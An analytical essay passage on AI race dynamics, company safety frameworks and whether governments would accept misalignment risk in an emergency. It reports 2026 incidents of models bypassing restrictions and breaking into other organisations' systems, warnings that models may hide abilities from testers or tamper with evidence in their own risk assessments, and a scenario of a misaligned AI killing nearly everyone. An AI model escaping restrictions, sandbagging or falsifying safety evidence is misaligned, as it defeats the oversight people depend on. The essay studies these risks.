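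OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to reduce safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must announce the reduction. A secret wartime project would struggle to meet these conditions. The leaders of the Manhattan Project could not confirm what German physicists were doing, and could hardly have announced that they were lowering a safeguard. Taken literally, the framework forbids reducing safeguards when a government would most want to. But OpenAI can change the framework, and was already rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

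Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to judge that releasing its own model would add little risk.

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments; make the case publicly as far as possible |
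| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google, 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Count this in favour of releasing its own | Misuse only |
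| Anthropic, 2026 | No clear lead, and rivals not known to be safe | Go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Board and an outside trust must approve if marginal risk is a major reason |

The marginal-risk argument, that a model adds little danger if rivals' models are already dangerous, is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, a second unguarded model gives them little extra help. But a misaligned model can cause a disaster whatever other models exist, so its developer adds nearly the full risk of that model to the total. Similarly, if two countries each run a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, the second nearly doubles the overall risk.

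Google roughly distinguishes misuse from misalignment in this way. It considers other companies' models when it decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, but does not list them as a factor in the corresponding test for misalignment. That test covers release and risky internal use, but Google does not require a model to pass it before further development. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish misuse from misalignment, and neither did Anthropic's 2025 footnote.

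Companies may also interpret their rules leniently when there is no emergency. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high hacking ability without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it owed those safeguards only for models that could also operate alone for long periods. The framework's wording supports the critics fairly well, since it calls for a misalignment report on any model with high capabilities in a tracked area. But that requirement appears in a passage about long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading is possible.

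### The pauses of 2026

Several developers admitted in 2026 that their models had bypassed restrictions during tests or training and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed parts of their work.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a late stage of training; its largest run also went on hold | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning |
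| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed date |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

The August figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and the length of the September halt comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI presents both the halt and the withheld model as part of a deliberate policy of pacing its work in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

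OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were keeping to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Pausing under those conditions counts against the simplest race models, in which a team without an enforceable agreement keeps cutting corners. The withheld model is probably the best example of restraint, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it.

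The pauses were short, though. Dario Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that loses six weeks in a year can still do in the other 46 weeks what used to take about 92.

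Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but there was no clear sign that investors objected. The pauses show that developers can and will halt large projects over failures far short of a catastrophe. But no government was demanding that either company keep going, and neither pause risked losing a war, so the pauses are much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a defence secretary with legal powers over it.

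OpenAI's safeguards also came after the problem. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that broke out in July. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to update its rules before any model reached the "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported early evidence that a model called Astra might already be at that level for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it two weeks later. OpenAI was still rewriting its rules when the first evidence arrived, even without the pressure of war.

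Both companies have since called for common limits. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Hours after he published his proposals, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing an agreed threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what governments would do. Such limits would help in an emergency only if they also applied to government projects, but according to WPXI, the risk assessments Amodei proposed were for commercial models.

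Amodei's essay contains arguments for both restraint and haste. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which an official could quote back to him in a war with such a state. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment has no exception for rivals, but it depends on the company's own judgement of a question that may stay unresolved for years.

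### Games about AI races

Without real cases to study, some researchers have used role-playing games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play leading states and AI companies and decide what to develop and how to deal with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that players often negotiated international agreements, which were hard to keep intact. It also reports that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

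RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In one, they respond to a cyberattack by AI systems without knowing who controls them, and much of the discussion is about who is responsible. The exercise tests how officials might handle an AI that is already loose, but not whether they would have approved it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, comes closest to addressing this question. In it, researchers at the leading American company find signs that their best system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee narrowly votes to continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everybody. In the other, the committee decides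 to slow down, and people keep control.

Both of the scenario's endings are invented, so it shows how such a decision could happen but not how often it would. The games are only slightly better evidence. Many people who design and attend them already worry about AI races, and the designers decide how likely a careless team is to cause a disaster. Players also face no real consequences. They may take risks because that makes the game more fun, or avoid them because they have guessed the lesson it is meant to teach.

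A more informative experiment would put half the teams in a wartime scenario and half in a peacetime one, tell both groups the same chance of misalignment, and compare what they deploy. The organisers of these games did not do this. Even in that experiment, players would know the chance of misalignment, which no real government would know.

### Misalignment and the atmosphere compared

Compton reportedly would have stopped the bomb project if the risk had been above about three in a million. AI researchers give far higher figures for their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, a probability more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

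The comparison is inexact because the researchers were guessing about advanced AI in general, over a long period, while Compton was talking about one project. Most of the researchers also do not study catastrophic risk. Karnofsky, who takes the danger seriously, does not think the catastrophic risk from today's systems is high.

Still, the estimates matter a lot under the simple rule. The table below assumes that a misaligned system would kill all 8.3 billion people and that using it would cut the chance of defeat by ten percentage points.

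| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Deaths a defeat must cause to justify the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 8.3 billion |
| 1% | 83 million | 830 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| 3 in a million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, defeat would have to kill everybody to justify taking the risk. At 0.1%, it would have to be about as deadly as the Second World War, and at Compton's figure a fairly small war would be enough. Two honest officials can therefore agree about the enemy and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks catastrophe is a hundred times less likely.

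The wartime physicists could settle their disagreement by calculating the energy balance of hot air under worst-case assumptions. Nobody has found a comparable calculation for misalignment. If researchers assume that a very capable model has harmful aims and hides them well, there is no safety margin left to calculate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls formal safety arguments an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that did not exist before. The physicists did not face this problem, since a larger bomb obeyed the same physics as a smaller one.

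The Trinity test showed within seconds that the bomb would not ignite the air, but an AI model that passes a test may still behave differently afterwards. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model might conceal its abilities from testers. In its 2026 policy, the company adds that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, so analysts should consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence.

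A bomb test is also over quickly, whereas a model stays in use, often in thousands of copies. If a deployed system had a 1-in-10,000 chance each week of causing a catastrophe, the chance over two years would be about 1%. The total risk would keep growing in an emergency without a clear end, such as the Cold War or a long AI race.

AI is easier to manage in other ways. It can fail on a small scale and so give warning, which atmospheric ignition could not. The incidents of 2026 harmed a few organisations and led to new safeguards. People can also switch a model off. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. These advantages depend on somebody watching for small failures and being free to act on them. A military that relied on a model in battle would be much slower to switch it off, and a model that was hiding its aims might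 not produce small failures.

### Fear, secrecy and fewer vetoes

Fear is one reason to expect officials to tolerate more misalignment risk in an emergency. If they believe that a rival's AI could disarm or conquer them, they will weigh that risk against a very large loss, and may be right to accept more of it. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 shows that a senior official can consider delay a greater risk than imperfect alignment even in peacetime. When the risk of misalignment is uncertain, frightened officials are also likely to choose the lower estimate.

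Outside checks on AI developers depend heavily on disclosure, so secrecy would remove many of the people who might correct them. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports, to share them unredacted with most of its staff, and in some cases to invite outside reviewers. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. If a government classified a project, that exception could cover most of the important information.

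Losing reviewers can make a serious fault much more likely to go unnoticed. If six independent groups examine a system and each has a 40% chance of noticing the fault, all six will miss it about 5% of the time. If secrecy leaves two groups, both will miss it 36% of the time. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller.

Under emergency sponsorship, fewer people would also be able to refuse the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report, and the board and an outside trust must approve it too if marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee provides oversight. All of these people might keep their posts, but the government could overrule them or go to another company.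 Anthropic recommends controls that could stop even a developer's chief executive from bypassing the company's usage policy, but they would be little use against a government that could lawfully order the company to remove them.

### Reasons a government might be more careful

A military needs weapons that do what commanders intend, so it has its own reason to reject an unreliable system. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires the AI that agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable. This pressure should work well against a model that disobeys often enough for testers to notice, but much less well against one that behaves correctly for months and has a small chance of turning on its operators. It may even favour such a model, because commanders who had spent a year worrying that a supplier's AI would refuse orders would welcome one that had never refused.

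A single national project might also end the race between American companies. According to Amodei, these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which leaves little time for safety work. If they merged, their joint lead over China might be 6 to 12 months. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competing teams usually means less risk. But the merger would help only if the project's managers spent the lead on safety, and the government would have set up the project because it was in a hurry. The merger would also remove the rivals who now publicise each other's failures, and it might lead China to speed up.

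Losing control of an AI is a kind of defeat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that would justify racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are also reasons not to race. Someone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power should expect rivals to go to great lengths, perhaps war, to stop anyone from building it first. The same person should expect a system that powerful to be very dangerous if its makers lose control of it. The winners of the race would also hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

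They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the other will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 2 |

A government with these preferences should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1-in-3 chance that its rival will do the same. Suppose war is near and falling behind looks much worse, so that holding back while the rival races is worth −10 instead of 0. The government then needs to be more than 75% confident that its rival will hold back. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both, but the emergency makes it much harder to reach.

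Katzke and Futerman's argument also requires the government to believe that losing control is a serious possibility. If it thinks the risk is negligible, it will prefer winning the race alone to mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore good advice for a government that shares their view of the danger, but it poorly predicts what other governments will do. Mutual restraint also requires some way for each side to check that the other is complying, which is hard when training takes place inside ordinary-looking data centres.

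### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk without a war

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today might reasonably accept a high chance of catastrophe even in peacetime. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

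In a simple version of the argument, people have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy young adults. If p is the chance that the attempt kills everybody, going ahead gives them a longer expected life whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence gave people only 100 more years, the limit would be 60%, and with 50 years it would be 20%.

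Even on these terms, there is a good case for waiting while safety improves quickly. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk p is 20% today, going ahead gives 80% of people now alive the longer life on average. Waiting a year does better if p falls below about 19.4%, so the year's safety work has to cut the risk by only 0.6 percentage points. For a six-week delay, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is more than enough. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best course is often to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A government racing a rival would be tempted to skip that pause.

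The most serious objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, as he acknowledges. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that, for a utilitarian who counts future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Anyone who gives future people much weight will reject the 97% figure.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient chooses the operation but a few companies or officials would choose for everybody. An 80-year-old with a few years left might take a gamble that a 20-year-old would refuse. Bostrom's argument would also justify the same risk in any year, so it gives no reason to treat an emergency as special and would excuse a wartime government too easily.

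Most Americans do not seem willing to accept more risk from AI in exchange for faster development. In a survey of American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

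The two surveys covered ordinary times, not how much risk people would accept if their country were losing a war. The Gallup survey gives some idea of how opinion might divide, since about four in five respondents also thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In peacetime, people can hold both views without having to choose.
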